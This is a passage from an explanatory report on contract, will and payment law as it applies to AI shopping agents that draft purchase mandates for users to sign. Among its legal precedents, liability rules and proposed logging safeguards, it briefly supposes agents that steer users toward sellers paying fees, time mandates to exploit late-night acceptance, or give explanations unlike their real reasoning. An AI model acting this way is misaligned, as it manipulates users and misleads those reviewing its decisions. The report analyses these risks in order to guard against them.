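The leading case concerned Mrs. Gallie, a 78-year-old woman who agreed to give her house to her nephew if she could live there rent-free for life. The nephew and his friend, Mr. Lee, told her that the document carried out this agreement. She had broken her glasses and didn't discover that it gave her interest in the house to Lee, according to the case note *Contracts-Mistake-Non Est Factum*. The document described the transfer as a sale. Lee used it to get a £2,000 mortgage but fell behind on the payments, and the lender sought possession of the house,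 according to the summary *Saunders v Anglia Building Society (Gallie v Lee)*.

The House of Lords sided with the lender in *Saunders v Anglia Building Society* in 1970. It limited the defense to people who can't read, or who can't understand a document without an explanation, and required the transaction to be essentially different from the one they intended. Under a later ruling, *Norwich and Peterborough Building Society v Stead*, the signer must also prove this difference and show that they acted responsibly, even if they are illiterate.

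Signing away a house to the wrong man wasn't different enough from what the signer intended, so buying canvas shoes instead of leather boots certainly isn't. A user who saw a rabbit for $150 and signed a mandate for $1,500 would have a better argument, because hardly anyone can read a mandate's encoded fields. The user depends on the screen much as an illiterate signer depended on whoever read the deed aloud. But a court might still see the purchase on the screen and the one in the mandate as the same purchase of a pet, differing only in price.

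Unconscionability is unlikely to help with the shoes, because $210 is an ordinary price and the shop didn't take advantage of anyone.

### Drafters who inherit

Courts are more suspicious of a will when the person who wrote it also benefits from it, partly because the person who signed it is no longer alive to explain what they wanted. In *Barry v. Butlin* (1838), the Privy Council held that such a drafter must remove the suspicion by satisfying the court that the will expresses what the dead person really wanted. The attorney in that case had prepared a will that benefited him, but the evidence satisfied the court, and it upheld the will.

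How much evidence a drafter needs depends on the circumstances. In *Wintle v. Nye* (1959), a solicitor had drafted a complicated will that left him the remainder of an elderly client's large estate. A jury found in his favor, but the House of Lords overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not made clear how heavy the solicitor's burden of proof was. In these cases, a drafter has to show that the person knew and approved of the contents, which is much closer to proof of informed intent than a valid signature is.

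California has a stricter rule. According to the California Law Revision Commission's *Donative Transfer Restrictions* (2008), the legislature acted after reports in 1993 that an attorney was drafting estate plans for elderly clients with large gifts to himself and his colleagues. Under California's *Probate Code section 21380*, courts presume that a gift to the drafter is the product of fraud or undue influence, and no evidence can rebut this. The same applies to gifts to the drafter's close relatives and employees, and to people at a law firm in which the drafter has an ownership interest. Courts also presume fraud or undue influence when a dependent adult makes a gift to a carer, but the carer can keep it by proving by clear and convincing evidence that nothing improper happened. A carer who tries and fails must pay the costs of the case, including attorney's fees.

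Under *Probate Code section 21384*, a client can make such a gift safely if an independent attorney meets them without any beneficiary present, explains the consequences, tries to find out whether anyone has defrauded or pressured them, and signs a certificate. The attorney who drafted the document can't certify it unless the gift is to a carer. *Probate Code section 21370* defines an independent attorney as one with no legal, business, financial, professional or personal relationship with the person who stands to gain.

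### What a bank must do before it relies on a signature

A will usually has one suspect, the beneficiary who drafted it. A guarantee can involve an innocent lender as well. *Etridge* combined eight appeals in which wives had put up their share of the family home as security for their husbands' business debts. In seven of them the bank was trying to enforce the security, and the wife replied that her husband had obtained her signature by undue influence. (The eighth was a wife's claim against her solicitor.)

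A bank can't see what happens between a couple at home. The House of Lords nevertheless decided that it must take precautions whenever someone guarantees another person's debts for non-commercial reasons. If it doesn't, courts treat it as knowing about any undue influence or misrepresentation by the borrower, and it can lose its security. The judgment sets out roughly these steps for the future:

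1. The bank writes to the wife directly. It tells her that a solicitor acting for her must confirm having explained the documents, and that the purpose is to stop her from later disputing that they bind her. She chooses the solicitor.
2. With the husband's permission, the bank sends the solicitor details of his debts and the proposed loan.
3. If the bank suspects that he has misled or pressured her, it tells the solicitor why.
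4. The solicitor meets the wife in person, without the husband. In plain language, the solicitor explains that she could lose her home, discusses how serious the risk is and makes clear that the decision is hers.
5. If she agrees, the solicitor confirms the advice to the bank in writing.

The solicitor doesn't have to approve of the deal, because adults are free to make unwise decisions. Lord Bingham thought these steps would almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the deal, but only reduce the risk that he had coerced her.

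Four of the seven wives won their appeals, although for three of them this meant only that their cases could continue. Mrs. Wallace, for example, could go to trial because the solicitor involved had not been acting for her. The wives' lawyers had argued that advice in such cases was often so superficial that the whole system was a charade, and that the banks knew this. An approval screen could become a similar charade if a provider complied with a rule requiring an "explanation" by adding another page for the user to tap through.

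### A finger on the salesperson's tablet

In American solar sales, the seller can control the draft, the screen and the delivery of the documents. The *Solar Financing Market Issue Spotlight* (2024), from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, describes how door-to-door salespeople can offer an installation contract and an instant loan together on a tablet. Some lenders' markups and fees raise the amount borrowed to 30% or more above the cash price.

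The National Consumer Law Center, a nonprofit, collected 25 recent court cases for its *Recommendations for guidance on how sellers can satisfy requirements for written disclosures* (2024). In a common account, the salesperson misdescribes the deal and asks the homeowner to touch the screen, which in some cases shows only a signature line. The signing software can then use that one touch as several signatures, for example to accept electronic delivery, acknowledge the legal disclosures and agree to the contract. The documents go to an email address that the salesperson has just created.

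Mary Ann Jones, 83, said that a salesman had offered her free solar panels through a government program and had her touch his tablet. She ended up with a 25-year loan of more than $52,000 while living on $960 a month. The email address given as hers included the words "your solar guy". Another homeowner thought she was asking for an estimate and later found her signature on two loan contracts, for about $59,000 and $65,000.

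Most of these accounts are allegations, but there are many of them:

- In Michigan, the state is suing Climax Solar and the companies that financed its sales. The Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel Files Lawsuit Against Solar Company, Financial Institutions* (2026) estimates that about 1,700 consumers took part in $81 million of financed transactions, with more than $22 million in hidden financing costs. Salespeople allegedly rushed many of them through electronic contracts in one home visit.
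- New York is suing Attyx. By the state's estimate, the company and its predecessor together installed more than 4,500 systems and earned around $275 million. Kinniburgh (2026), in *New York Sues Solar Company, Says It Cheated Thousands*, reports over 200 complaints to the attorney general. The state's utility regulator had already revoked the company's license for misleading marketing. Attyx told the regulator that less than 2% of its installations had led to complaints there.
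- The Federal Trade Commission and California sued Ygrene, a home-improvement lender. The FTC alleged that contractors hurried people through small print on phones and tablets, often the contractors' own, and forged some signatures.

According to Roofing Contractor, Attyx's salespeople allegedly described some of the electronic documents as applications or permission for a credit check. If they did, that would support a strong misrepresentation claim, and perhaps even be one of the rare cases of *non est factum*.

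Extra records did not always help, because a dishonest seller could fake those too. A California regulator's order, DBO (2020), barred a contractor from a state financing program after several homeowners said that someone had impersonated them on a legally required confirmation call. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Sues SunRun, Bright Planet, and Elevate Solar* (2024), the state alleges that a similar call followed an electronic signature with the customer's initials in the wrong order.

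Real recordings can help the customer. In a California case described in the NCLC letter, a trial court found that a recorded conversation did not show that an elderly man knew his daughter had just taken out a loan in his name. Technical logs have also helped, often by showing that the seller created the email address or that the signature came from the seller's internet connection. A mandate's signature would be harder to forge in this way if the key were on the user's own phone, but a provider that signs with its own key would need such logs to show that the user was there at all.

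Federal law requires people to agree to electronic disclosures in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can open them. As a partial fix, NCLC's *Policy Recs for Solar Panel Transactions* (2024) recommends that regulators state that a tap on the seller's own tablet can never demonstrate this.

Even customers with valid complaints may recover little. The FTC sent 960 Ygrene customers an average of about $3,000 each, but the settlement left the company's claims on their homes in place. In Connecticut, a court imposed a $5 million judgment on Vision Solar, which was bankrupt and couldn't pay. A separate settlement required its largest financing partner to give relief to defrauded borrowers, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces New Developments to Hold Solar Industry Accountable* (2026).

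### Does an AI drafter count as interested?

When a user buys boots, the company that runs the language model may gain from the sale, though the model itself does not. The California rule on wills is a useful comparison because it covers the drafter's employees and associates as well as the drafter. Legislators evidently understood that people can write documents to benefit someone close to them. Treating the provider as the drafter would extend the rule only slightly, since the provider builds the agent, writes its instructions and perhaps collects a fee on the sale.

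The statute wouldn't apply to someone paying $210 for shoes, because it covers only gifts. Its standard of independence would still be a demanding test for mandates. A provider that ran the trusted surface and earned a sales fee would fail it, and so would an AI model that checked a draft written by another model from the same company.

Undue influence is more flexible, since the House of Lords refused to limit it to a list of relationships. Someone who has let an agent do all their shopping for a year arguably trusts the provider to look after their interests. But courts might compare the provider to a bank, which normally doesn't have that kind of relationship of trust with its customers.

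The requirement that the transaction call for an explanation is a bigger obstacle. A $220 limit for boots looks normal. It calls for an explanation only when compared with the original request for "about $150", which the mandate doesn't contain. A user who saved the conversation could make the comparison, but the gap might still look too small to suggest that anyone had abused their trust.

The cause of a bad draft matters too, because influence is "undue" only if it is misused. There is no misuse when an agent misreads a request by mistake, but there probably is when a provider tells its agent to prefer the sellers who pay the highest fees. Lord Nicholls gives a fairly similar example, of a husband who abuses his wife's trust by putting his own interests first when he chooses for both of them. Users can rarely see an agent's instructions, so a rule that made the provider explain the draft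 would help them greatly.

Even then, the user's contract for the shoes is with the shop. Courts are unlikely to extend the rule in *Etridge* to ordinary sales and require the shop, like the bank in that case, to take precautions whenever an agent with a commission brings it an order. A guarantee is suspicious on its face because the guarantor usually gets nothing in return, whereas the buyer gets a pair of shoes. Courts might be more willing to extend the rule if the shop had paid the provider to favor it, since the shop would then know about the arrangement.

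Faraoni, in *AI-Enabled Manipulative Techniques*, asks whether a contract is valid in England if AI manipulated someone into signing it. He is concerned with systems that identify and exploit weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Faraoni (2024), in *A Contract Law Perspective on Manipulative Persuasive Technology*, adds that such systems can find connections in users' data that humans can't see, and influence people without their noticing. This kind of influence is hard to fit within the traditional grounds for setting aside a signature, which mostly depend on a false statement, a threat or an abuse of trust. An agent may need none of these if it has learned that a user accepts almost anything late at night and presents its mandates then. In his book, *Contract Law and Computational Manipulation*, Faraoni calls the effect on contracts an under-researched gray area, in EU countries as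 well as in England.

### European rules on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Leiser (2024), who studies AI-powered dark patterns, thinks effective regulation through Article 5 is necessary to protect people's autonomy.

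The harm requirement will probably exclude most shopping. Overpaying $15 for boots isn't significant harm to one person. But the article also mentions harm to groups, so a regulator could try to argue that $180 million in overpayments across a million users qualifies. The penalty is a fine, and the article has no provision voiding a contract signed under the banned influence, so whether the user can get out of it still depends on national contract law.

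The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive suits small purchases better because it doesn't require significant harm. It prohibits false statements and misleading omissions if they are likely to change an average consumer's decision. An agent's provider that hid a cheaper shop could therefore violate the directive even if everything on the screen was true. The directive also bans search results that conceal payments for a higher ranking, though it isn't clear that a mandate's list of three shops counts as search results.

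Under the directive, courts and regulators can require a business to prove its factual claims, and may treat a claim as false if the business doesn't. Since 2022, consumers harmed by an unfair practice must have access to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or, where appropriate, an end to the contract. But a user whose provider misled them could still find it hard to cancel a purchase from an innocent shop.

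The European Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act to deal with dark patterns and other online practices that these rules handle poorly. It held a public consultation in 2025, and its 2026 work program scheduled a proposal for the last quarter. The act is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on its text.

### The cost of suspicion

Stronger presumptions could add a lot to the cost of small purchases. A half-hour meeting with a lawyer who charged $300 an hour would add $150 to the cost of a $210 pair of shoes. Shops might also refuse orders from agents if a court could later cancel those orders, just as banks might stop lending against family homes if they couldn't rely on a spouse's signature.

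In *Etridge*, Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence behind every Christmas present from a child to a parent. He also refused to make solicitors investigate each marriage for signs of pressure, because this would be intrusive, expensive and often inconclusive. He let the wife's solicitor act for the husband too, largely to save money. California's *Probate Code section 21382* similarly exempts gifts of $5,000 or less from the presumption against drafters, unless the whole estate is small.

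The objection is convincing against requiring independent advice before each purchase. It is much weaker against requiring an interested drafter to explain itself after a complaint, as in *Barry v. Butlin*, because that expense arises only if there is a dispute. A provider can keep the user's request and the agent's instructions at little cost. It could then show why "about $150" became $220, and an honest provider would usually have a good explanation, such as shipping costs.

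An exemption for small transactions also works less well for agents than for wills. People make few wills, so a drafter who wants to steal through one needs a large gift. An agent's provider can gain far more from a million small purchases, and a $5,000 threshold would exempt nearly all of them. A presumption based on the pattern across many mandates would work better. Few shoppers would go to court over $15, and many have accepted terms that rule out class actions, so a regulator would probably have to bring the case.

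## Who bears the loss when a payment was approved but unwanted?

Calling the bank about a $210 pair of shoes is easier than suing, and it brings in payment law, which determines whether the user can get back money that has already left the account. Whether the user owes the shop for the shoes is a separate question of contract law.

Under payment law, whether a person authorized a payment doesn't always determine whether they bear the loss. A British customer who is tricked into sending money to a criminal has authorized the payment but can often get a refund from the banks. An American who lends a debit card to a relative may have to pay for purchases the relative made without permission.

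### Debit cards in the United States

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic payments from bank accounts. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for US retail banks, summarizes its main protections. A consumer who reports an unauthorized transfer within two days of discovering it can lose at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for a report within 60 days, and after that there may be no limit. If the consumer denies authorizing a transfer, the bank has to prove that the consumer authorized it.

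However, the definition of "unauthorized" is narrow. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized only if someone else initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. Even then, it doesn't count if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting the person's transfers. Under the official comment, the consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker, for example, exceeds the authority they were given.

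If someone lends a nephew a debit card to buy $20 of groceries and he spends $400, the cardholder bears the whole $400. The bankers' white paper warns that the same "access device" rule may leave people liable for an AI agent's spending if they share their payment details with it.

Some lawyers who advise banks worry about the opposite result. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, thinks banks may unwittingly end up covering agents' mistakes, and asks whether a debit card has been stolen if an agent uses it to buy 260 chicken nuggets. The consumer would still have to show that they received no benefit. They might also argue that somebody tricked them into giving the agent their details, since a transfer counts as unauthorized when the person making it obtained access through fraud.

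The wording of the exclusion also fits software badly. It applies to a "person", which Regulation E defines as a human being or an organization. A user of a commercial agent has arguably given access to the company that runs it, so the exclusion could still apply. Someone who runs a model on their own computer has given access to nobody else, but a court might treat the agent's transfers as the user's own, which would also leave the user with the loss.

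### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorized use to $50 and puts the burden of proof on the card issuer. But use isn't unauthorized if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". A mandate is good evidence of such authority, at least for purchases within its limits.

Cardholders who benefit from letting someone else use their account can also lose the right to claim that a charge was unauthorized. The bankers' white paper cites a 2001 Connecticut case about a man who received $25 a month for letting someone be a secondary user of his account. He couldn't claim unauthorized use, even if someone other than the secondary user had made the charges. Contracts can also make the cardholder liable. A Citibank credit card agreement makes cardholders pay for transactions by people they let use the account, even if the cardholders "did not intend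 to be responsible".

Credit cards give shoppers a second way to dispute a charge, one that doesn't depend on whether they authorized it. Regulation Z lets a cardholder dispute a charge when goods never arrive or differ from what the seller agreed to supply. Regulation E has no equivalent for debit cards, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that the two kinds of card give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Someone who lets an agent choose the payment method may therefore lose this right without realizing it if the agent uses a debit card.

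The card networks voluntarily fill part of this gap. They promise cardholders zero liability for unauthorized transactions and allow additional chargebacks, in which the card issuer reverses a payment and the merchant may lose the money. Newer payment systems, such as stablecoin systems, may not offer these protections. The white paper warns that agents looking for low fees could send payments through them.

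### The European rule on records

The EU's second Payment Services Directive addresses what a signed record proves more directly than the American rules do. Under article 72, when a payer denies authorizing a payment, the payment firm must prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. The firm's record that someone used the payment instrument is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the payer authorized the payment, or that the payer committed fraud or was grossly negligent. A firm that alleges fraud or gross negligence must produce supporting evidence.

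The rule in article 72 would be most useful to someone whose agent's provider signed the mandate with its own key. The bank couldn't win just by producing the record, and might need evidence from the phone that the user was there. But the words "not necessarily" still allow a court to find a good record convincing. The rule also doesn't help a user who admits pressing "Approve", because it concerns whether the payer consented, not whether they understood.

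Another part of the directive, article 76, gives refunds for some payments that the payer did authorize. It applies to payments made through the seller, as card payments are, if two conditions hold:

- The payer didn't approve an exact amount.
- The final amount was more than the payer could reasonably have expected, given their past spending, their contract with the bank and the circumstances.

The payer has eight weeks to request a refund under Article 76, which seems to suit open mandates. The bank would argue that anyone who approves a ceiling of €220 should expect to pay up to that amount. The payer could reply that they had asked for boots at about €150, but they would need to prove it. Article 76 also only concerns the amount, so a payer who received canvas shoes for €150 instead of boots wouldn't qualify for a refund.

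The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed in November 2025 on a regulation to replace most of these rules. It would make payment firms refund customers deceived by someone impersonating the firm. The new rules come with a transition period, so banks still have to follow the directive for now.

### A valid instruction and a refund

In 2018, fraudsters convinced Fiona Philipp and her husband that they were helping an official investigation. She told Barclays to send £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates, and the money disappeared. She sued the bank for carrying out her instructions.

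In *Philipp v. Barclays* (2023), the UK Supreme Court rejected Philipp's main claim against the bank. Fraudsters had lied to her about the reasons for the payments, but she did want the bank to make them, so her instructions were valid and Barclays had to follow them. The court left it to regulators, the government and Parliament to decide whether banks should bear such losses. It let her continue with a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

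The court treated instructions from a customer's agent differently. If a bank has reasonable grounds to believe the agent is defrauding the customer, it must make inquiries before paying, because nobody gives an agent authority to defraud them. The judges were thinking of human agents, such as a dishonest company director. Still, a customer could try a similar argument if a bank saw hundreds of AI agents suddenly paying the same new account and did nothing.

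Britain then changed who pays without changing what counts as authorized. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making bank transfers within the UK. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. The limit was £85,000 per claim when the scheme began. Firms can refuse to reimburse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. According to the Payment Systems Regulator, firms returned well over 80% of the money lost in covered cases in the first nine months.

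Philipp wouldn't have qualified, because her money went abroad. A shopper who bought the wrong shoes wouldn't qualify either, because the scheme doesn't cover card payments or ordinary disputes with genuine sellers. But the scheme shows that a legislature or regulator can accept the record of a payer's approval as accurate and still move the loss to someone better able to prevent it.

### Three versions of the boots purchase

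The table gives the likely results for three purchases under the same mandate, which has a $220 ceiling. American courts have not settled how these rules apply to AI agents, so the American columns are partly guesswork.

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | EU card |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $260, above the ceiling | The user may bear it all | The user has a good case for a refund | The bank should refund the payment |
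| The agent bought canvas shoes for $210 | The user bears it | The user bears it | The user bears it unless they return the shoes |
| The same, because the shop falsely described the shoes as waterproof | Depends mainly on the card network's rules | The user has a good case for a refund | The user has a claim against the shop and can return the shoes |

The constraint check should stop the $260 purchase. If a payment company skips the check, the mandate becomes the user's best evidence. A card issuer that could see a $220 limit can hardly argue that the agent appeared to have authority to spend $260. In the EU, the user could argue that they never consented to the payment. A debit card user could still lose under the Regulation E exclusion, which was written for people who exceed the authority they were given. The user could reply that they gave the agent only a token for purchases up to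 $220, not general access, but that argument is untested.

The canvas shoes are the hardest case for the user because the agent stayed within the mandate and the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered. Wagman calls such purchases "authorized, delivered, and wrong", and gives the example of an agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Existing dispute rules may offer a remedy in some cases, but they don't make clear who bears a loss caused by the agent's judgment.

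The best remedy is probably the return policy. EU consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody needs to determine what the user meant. The consumer may have to pay for return shipping, and the right doesn't cover flights or fixed-date concert tickets, which are among the purchases where an agent's mistake could be most expensive.

In the third version, a false description on the shop's page misled the agent. The user can dispute the charge because the goods don't match that description, and the signed mandate doesn't refute this complaint. The user's position is weaker if the shop described the shoes honestly but falsely claimed that a cheaper pair had sold out. The goods then match the order, and the user has to show that the lie affected the agent's choice.

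### AP2's table of evidence

The first version of AP2 included a table meant to outline how the parties could divide liability. The table lists the evidence for six situations, but not who pays in each. AP2 presents it as a guide, since each payment network sets its own liability rules.

Two of the six cases involve an agent picking the wrong item. In one, the agent puts blue shoes in the cart instead of red, and the user approves the cart. The evidence is the user's signature on a cart that shows blue shoes. In the other, while the user is away, the agent buys something that violates the signed mandate, and comparing the mandate with the cart reveals the error.

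The canvas shoes fit neither description, because the user never approved that cart and comparing it with the mandate shows no error. The table has no row for a mandate that was already wrong when the user signed it, though the "Prompt Playback" field in that version might at least have preserved the word "waterproof".

The text around the table is clearer about who should pay. It states that accountability should fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer in the vast majority of cases, and on the agent only if an important decision by the agent was wrong. Its example is a fraudster who takes over a user's agent. PayPal's post about supporting AP2 leaves out this exception and ties accountability to the user, merchant or issuer, "not the agent". Turning "waterproof walking boots" into "footwear" also seems like an important decision, but under these principles the drafter's provider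 would often pay nothing.

Version 0.2 of AP2 leaves payment networks to decide who bears a loss. That is sensible for a technical standard, but it means a user can't find out from AP2 whether anyone will refund a bad purchase.

### Everyone would prefer that someone else pay

Large American banks have mostly responded by keeping agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions. JPMorgan is also blocking them while it builds its own tools. Bank of America is limiting access until it has worked out who is liable for payments that AI authorizes, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

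Besides liability, banks worry that agents could move idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% interest on deposits that now earn none would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined earnings.

Citi went further in November, according to the Korean journalist 송 (*씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, 2026). Its new terms treat everything an outside agent does with a customer's permission as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. PNC, Citizens and other banks have also changed their terms, and Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on November 24.

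These terms may not be enforceable under Regulation E. The act it implements doesn't let consumers waive its protections by contract, and the exclusion for people to whom the customer gave access doesn't cover a hacker who breaks into an agent. The terms are more likely to hold when the agent itself makes a mistake, since the exclusion already suggests that the customer bears that loss. Regulators are examining whether the banks' policies are unfair to customers, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026).

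Merchants are worried about chargebacks. At a Consumer Bankers Association symposium in the fall of 2025, participants warned that merchants could lose money on purchases the customer had authorized, while also paying to handle traffic from agents that never buy anything. A merchant that sent exactly what the agent ordered reasonably wants a signed mandate, because without one a customer who regrets a purchase could blame the agent.

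Agent providers are trying to limit their liability. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes contracts in which providers disclaim responsibility for purchases, though courts may find the most one-sided terms unconscionable. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns to the merchant and preserve the usual card dispute rights.

Well before AI agents began shopping, consumer groups such as NCLC were asking Congress to extend Regulation E to payments induced by fraud. That would help people whose agents fall for a scam, but not the buyer of the canvas shoes, because nobody committed fraud in that case. A New York enforcement attorney quoted by PYMNTS would make AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Liability would then depend largely on whether "instructions" meant the user's request or the mandate.

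The bankers' white paper favors private rules that cover everyone involved, including AI developers, and says new federal rules are unlikely in the short term. The card networks' zero-liability policies are a good precedent, since the networks adopted them to persuade people to use cards. Wagman is more skeptical, because every company writing the rules would want another company to bear the loss.

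### Does a mandate help the buyer in a dispute?

A mandate helps the buyer when the purchase broke the mandate's limits or when someone altered the payment afterward. The bank and the shop can then check the mandate instead of relying on the buyer's word. Mandates also help buyers indirectly, since shops that lose less money to false complaints can charge lower prices.

When a purchase stays within the mandate's limits, the mandate mainly helps the bank and the merchant. American and European rules both require the bank to prove that the buyer authorized a payment, and a signed mandate is the kind of proof it needs. AP2's first version describes mandates as extra evidence that merchants can use in disputes, and Future of Privacy Forum notes that an agent's action logs could likewise help companies show that the user gave authorization. Without a mandate, the buyer of the canvas shoes could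 at least say, "I never agreed to this," and leave the bank to prove otherwise.

Protections against unauthorized payments were designed for theft and borrowed cards, so they help buyers less as authorization becomes easier to prove. Unless the rules on who bears losses also change, better records will probably leave honest buyers paying for more of their agents' mistakes.

One alternative is to put the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. Wagman's example is the switch to chip cards, when the networks made the party that hadn't adopted chips bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. When a mandate is badly drafted, the agent's provider can usually prevent the loss most cheaply, because it can improve the drafting for every user at once. Some symposium participants doubted that regulators could produce good behavior by shifting liability. A small provider might also be unable to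 pay.

The cost of refunds depends on how often agents get things wrong. If agents caused a $60 loss once in 200 purchases, refunds would add about 0.14% to the cost of Forter's average agent order. If they did so once in 20 purchases, refunds would add about 1.4%, or $3 per purchase, which could be more than the provider earns from the sale. Dishonest claims would raise both figures, so a provider offering these refunds would need a way to check what the user originally asked for.

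## What would make a signed record better evidence of informed intent?

Keeping the user's original request is the simplest way to show what they asked for, and one of the easiest improvements to make. AP2's standard mandates don't include it.

### Keeping the request

Ordinary code could copy the user's exact words as they arrive and put a digest of them in the mandate, beside the agent's draft. Anyone with the original words could later check them against the digest and would see "about $150" next to $220. An agent could still misread a request, but this check would expose the mistake. The digest would also protect shops, because a user who regretted a purchase couldn't rewrite the request afterward.

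One sentence may not be enough to show what the user meant, because the user may have mentioned the trip an hour earlier or asked whether $150 was a sensible budget. Saving the whole conversation would solve this, but people tell their agents about illnesses and debts, and a large store of such conversations would attract thieves and advertisers.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes a partial solution. Mandato is an unfinished program that sits between an agent and the services it uses and checks each action against a signed mandate. Its log can hold digests of sensitive details, and the owner of those details reveals them only if a dispute requires it. Similarly, a shopper's phone could keep the conversation while the provider kept a digest. The digest should include a random number, because otherwise someone could guess a short request and check the guess against the digest. The main drawback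 is that a user who lost the phone would also lose the evidence, unless they had a backup.

### What the agent looked at and what the user saw

The request doesn't show why the agent put three particular shops on the list. The agent could write down its reasons, but Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, warn that a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision. A log of the pages it opened is better evidence. If the agent opened the page with the $140 boots and then left that shop out, an investigator would know to ask why.

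A separate program, not the agent, should keep this list. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a design for coding agents in which such a program holds the keys and signs a record of each action that uses them. Every record contains a digest of the one before it, and outside services receive the latest digest, so nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. The program also records refusals. For mandates, a log of refusals could show that the user rejected a $220 ceiling twice before approving it.

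The phone could save the text and layout of the approval screen in the same way and put their digest in the mandate. That would fill the gap in AP2's dispute procedure, which doesn't require a record of the screen. But malicious software controlling the phone could save a false copy, and no log can list shops the agent never looked for.

### Did a human approve this purchase?

Ganesan's design attaches two flags to each action. One means the action is within the mandate, and the other means a human approved that specific action. If the second flag is on, the record must include the person's own signature over a digest of the action, so the agent can't just turn that flag on itself.

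For the canvas shoes, the first flag would be on and the second off. A bank or a court would see immediately that nobody had reviewed the shoes before the purchase. An expert can already work this out from who signed the closed mandate in AP2's records, but a flag is much harder to overlook. It takes almost no effort to add, and although it doesn't prevent bad purchases, it would stop a company from presenting approval of a general limit as approval of a particular pair of shoes.

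Ganesan hasn't built the full system, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether people would read its approval requests carefully.

### Narrower limits

Tight limits reduce what can go wrong between the signature and the purchase. Desai and Riedl think software can do much of what agency law does for human agents. The law mostly deals with an employee's overspending after it happens, but a payment system can refuse the purchase. In their example, a historian tells an agent to buy anything on an obscure theory and forgets to set a price limit. Two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other, so the cheapest copy of one book costs $24 million, and the card company declines the payment.

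This is convincing for enormous errors, but a card company has no reason to decline $210 for shoes, so the mandate itself has to be narrower. Racioppi's design sorts actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need confirmation and those it may never take. A boots mandate could allow purchases up to $165 automatically, require confirmation for those from $165 to $185, and prohibit anything above $185. Racioppi also allows a cap on total payments over a period. If a wallet applied one cap to all of a user's mandates, 50 mandates for $220 each would no longer allow $11,000 in payments.

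An early expiry date does little harm if the user already has a deadline. However, narrow limits cause more failed purchases and interruptions, and Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. The confirmation band should therefore be small.

Some wishes can't be expressed as limits. Racioppi plans to measure what share of users' needs the design's rules can express, which would be a useful test for AP2 too. The design doesn't try to stop an agent that follows every rule but still does something foolish.

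### The approval screen

A wallet can prevent many mismatches by using ordinary code to build the screen from the data the user is about to sign. This would bring it much closer to "what you see is what you sign". But even if the screen shows the draft accurately, the draft may not match the user's request, so the user also needs help comparing the two.

The simplest method is to print the request above the draft and let the user compare them. Racioppi's approval console does something similar at a later stage, showing the relevant clause of the mandate beside the agent's proposed action. A language model could go further and point out differences, for example: "You asked for waterproof boots. This mandate allows any footwear." This would help users see omissions, which are the hardest errors to notice.

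Some indirect evidence supports this. In Qin and Duan's experiment, far fewer people approved unlimited spending when the screen had a plain explanation and a risk label. But users may treat a screen with no highlights as proof that the draft is fine, much as programmers relaxed when code passed its test. The model that highlights the draft also shouldn't be the one that wrote it.

The screen could also leave important terms blank, such as the maximum price and the last purchase date, so that the user has to choose them instead of accepting the agent's suggestions. Most participants in the study by Tang and colleagues left a harmful preselected setting unchanged, so removing the preselection should help. Filling in the blanks would take a few extra seconds per mandate. A menu of $180, $220 and $260 would be much worse than a blank field because it would steer the user toward a higher price.

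### Can a short check show understanding?

Hospitals use a technique called teach-back, in which patients repeat instructions in their own words and a nurse corrects any mistakes. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) compared 239 patients who had the usual discharge from a Dutch emergency department with 244 who also did teach-back. Researchers then asked both groups about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up care and the symptoms that should bring them back.

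| | Usual discharge | Teach-back | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in understanding immediately afterward | 49.0% | 11.9% | 0.77 |
| Gap after two to four days | 53.1% | 34.1% | 0.49 |

An effect size of 0.77 means the groups' average scores differed by 0.77 standard deviations, which is fairly large. Teach-back helped most with the symptoms that should prompt a patient to return, where gaps fell from 41.3% to 8.1%. That is encouraging for mandates because an expiry date, like those symptoms, matters only if something goes wrong, so people tend to ignore it.

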